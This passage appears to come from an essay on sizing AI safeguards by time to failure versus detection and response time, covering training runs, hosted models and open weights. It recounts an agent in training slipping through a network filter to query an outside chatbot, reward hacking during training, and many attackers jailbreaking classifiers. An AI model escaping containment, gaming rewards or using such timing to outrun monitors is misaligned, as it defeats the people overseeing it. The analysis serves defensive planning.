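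An incident two months earlier gives an idea of how much. On 20 September, an agent in training used a gap in a network filter to send questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an alert came about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run was expected to stop automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. If the staff member had ordered a stop immediately and the 35-second system had worked, the run would have ended just under 16 minutes after the first successful query, with all but 35 seconds of that time passing before the order.

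People also need time to check whether an alert is real. TechSpot reported that OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity and to pause the activity if staff could not dismiss the alert within another 30. A developer who meets these targets can still take an hour to order a stop. If an agent can complete a harmful act in 20 minutes, the developer needs a faster process or a barrier that holds for much longer.

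Developers usually have more time to respond to reward hacking, because they can return to an earlier checkpoint. A late response then only wastes compute, as long as someone notices the hacking before the model is released or does damage outside the training run. The useful quantity is the warning time, the number of steps between the first detectable sign and the failure.

In the constant-growth example, hacks take 46 steps to rise from 1 percent of outputs to 50 percent. Halving the growth rate doubles this warning time to 92 steps. Cutting the starting share of hacks a hundredfold leaves the warning time at 46 steps, because it delays the first sign and the failure equally. If a detector can catch hacks once they reach 1 percent of outputs, and the developer needs 60 steps to confirm the problem and stop, only slower growth gives enough warning. Both measures help a developer who instead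 stops at a step chosen based on earlier runs.

### In a hosted model

A company that hosts a model can block an attacker's account or patch the vulnerability. Blocking can be quick, but it stops only one person, and only until they open another account. A patch usually takes longer but protects against everyone who uses the same method. The company should therefore measure both response times and use the slower one if attackers are likely to share methods.

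Combining evidence from several accounts makes it harder for an attacker to avoid notice by making a few attempts from each. OpenAI can do this when its AI agents and human reviewers look for misuse after a model's release, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

Large numbers of attackers can defeat even a strong safeguard. In Anthropic's reward programme, participants found one high-risk flaw in an estimated 1,736 hours of work on the production classifiers. At that rate, one attacker who worked for 18 hours before the company responded would have about a 1 percent chance of finding such a flaw. If a hundred attackers did the same, the chance that at least one would find such a flaw would be 65 percent.

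How fast the company has to respond also depends on what the attacker needs from the model. If a single answer supplies the missing step in making a weapon, the company has to act before the model gives that answer, because it can't take the answer back. A cyberattack might need thousands of calls to the model over several days, so the company could detect the attack an hour after the jailbreak succeeds and still prevent most of the harm. In Schwartau's test, P should run until the harm is done, which may be well after the model first complies.

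### After the weights are public

Open-weight models have "no undo button" (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, even a corrected version helps only if users choose to adopt it. Because the developer cannot stop an attack, R in Schwartau's formula is infinite and no finite time to failure can pass the test, so a delay has to be useful in some other way.

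A delay may be enough to stop attackers if the attack takes more resources than they have. According to the framework, running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial compute and expertise, which limits misuse mainly to well-resourced groups. But one attacker can remove a safeguard and publish the result for everyone else, so the fastest attacker matters most. Suppose breaking a safeguard takes a median of 2,000 hours, about a year of one expert's work. If 100 experts try independently and each one's chance of success per hour stays constant, the median time to the first success is 20 hours.

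Evaluators also have to compare attackers' budgets with future prices, because the weights will remain available. If the cost of an attack halves every year, a group that can afford only an eighth of the cost today will be able to afford the attack in three years.

A delay can also discourage casual misuse. Someone who would type a harmful question into a chatbot may not bother to fine-tune a model. This benefit shrinks once somebody publishes a copy without the safeguard, because the casual user then only has to download it. The delay should protect against accidental removal for longer, since people who fine-tune for harmless purposes have no reason to look for that copy.

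Security designers tend to put little weight on deterrence. In *Here's How Real Security Systems Should Be Designed*, Purvis (2013) summarizes the view of Mary Lynn Garcia, who wrote a textbook on physical protection, that deterrence has little value and a system should instead detect attackers and delay them long enough for a response. That is good advice for a site that expects determined intruders. But no response is possible once a model's weights are released, so deterrence may be one of the few benefits a safeguard still has. Deterrence is a weak reason to release a model that a determined attacker could use to kill many people.

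Finally, society may use the time to prepare. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present "a defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give cyber defenders an advantage that may be temporary. OpenAI urges governments and companies to find and fix weaknesses before powerful attack tools become widely available.

To adapt Schwartau's test to this case, we can replace D + R with the time defenders need to prepare. Fixing vulnerable software across an industry might take six months, but the 10,000-step attack that the filtered models withstood took only about 17 hours. Withholding the weights for six months while defenders use a hosted version would give them that time, and the developer could still publish the weights later.

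### Whether extra time makes developers careless

Supporters of delay can point out that every response takes time. Without some protection to slow it, an attack can succeed before even a developer who reacts in 16 minutes can stop it. They can also point out that safes are useful even though they can eventually be broken into.

The opposing argument is that developers may use the delay to train for longer. In the ten-run example, four of the ten unprotected runs had begun hacking by step 80, while none of the protected runs had. A developer who trusts the measure might train for 180 steps, by which point four of the ten protected runs have also begun hacking. The extra 100 steps may be worth having, but the resulting model is as likely to hack as one trained for 80 steps without the measure.

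Wider access can also cancel the benefit of a delay. With ten attackers and a company that takes 18 hours to respond, raising each attacker's median time to success from 40 hours to 400 reduces the chance of a breach from 96 to 27 percent. If the company widens access because it is reassured by this, and the number of attackers grows tenfold, the chance returns to 96 percent.

Safeguards influence release decisions. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Such a policy is sensible if the safeguards are as strong as the developers think, but developers who overestimate the time to failure may release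 a model they would otherwise have held back.

Schwartau was wary of this kind of overestimate. "Because we do not know the value of protection," he said in remarks quoted by IT World Canada, "we cannot trust it 100 per cent". He therefore sets P to zero for computer networks and asks how much damage an intruder could do during D + R. AI developers can measure some times to failure, so zero is probably too pessimistic as a best estimate, but the calculation is still worth doing with zero. If the result is unacceptable, the decision to release depends entirely on the estimated delay, and the developer should demand much stronger evidence for that estimate.

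Developers could measure how much of a safeguard's delay they use up by training the model for longer or releasing it more widely. Before testing the safeguard, they would write down how long they would train the model and how widely they would release it without the safeguard. They could later compare this plan with what they did. If training and access regularly expanded until the risk returned to its old level, the critics would be right about the effect on safety.

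After each release, a developer could check its estimate by recording when the first serious jailbreak appeared, or the first working copy of the model without its safeguards, and comparing that date with the prediction. Defenders could list the weaknesses they fixed during the delay and estimate how many they would have fixed anyway. A lack of disasters would do little to confirm these estimates, since Özcan and colleagues warn that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse so far isn't evidence of safety.

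Until such records exist, a delay should count most when the developer has timed its own response and the measured time to failure is much longer. This can be the case during training and for hosted models. For released weights, the measured delays are so much shorter than the time society needs to respond that they should count for little in a decision about a dangerous model.

### A decision procedure

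A developer can combine these considerations as follows.

1. Decide whether the failure is reversible. If the developer can return to a checkpoint before any harm occurs, the delay is worth roughly the training and staff time it saves, and a simple comparison of costs is enough. If the failure would release dangerous information or weights, treat it as permanent and continue.
2. Set the highest acceptable chance of failure according to how severe the harm would be. Do this before looking at the measured delay. A company might accept a 20 percent chance that someone gets its chatbot to swear, but even 1 percent could be too high for help with a biological weapon.
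3. Estimate how many attackers will try during the period of the decision. If they are likely to share what they find, assume that one success gives all of them access, and allow for a faster first success.
4. Measure the response time with surprise drills, from the start of an attack until it can do no more harm. Use one of the slower results. For released weights, use the time that defenders need to prepare.
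5. Calculate the required time to failure. With n attackers, a response time of T and an acceptable risk of q, a constant hazard requires a median of at least n × T × ln 2 / (−ln(1 − q)). For ten attackers, 18 hours and a risk of 1 percent, that is about 12,400 hours, roughly 300 times the 40 hours in the example. Compare the requirement with the time that outside testers measured, if they have tested the system.
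6. If the measured time is too short, compare the cost of a stronger safeguard with the cost of a faster response or narrower access. Cutting the response to 16 minutes lowers the requirement to about 180 hours. Restricting access to vetted users, so that the company expects only two attackers instead of ten, lowers it again to about 37, and the 40-hour safeguard is then just good enough. Monitoring isn't free: TechSpot reported an estimate of roughly 20 percent of the inference compute that the monitored models use.

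If no practical combination meets the requirement, the developer should decide as if the safeguard were absent. For a hosted model, that may mean limiting access to the dangerous capability. For an open-weight model, it means relying on worst-case tests like those run on gpt-oss and keeping the weights private if the results are unacceptable.
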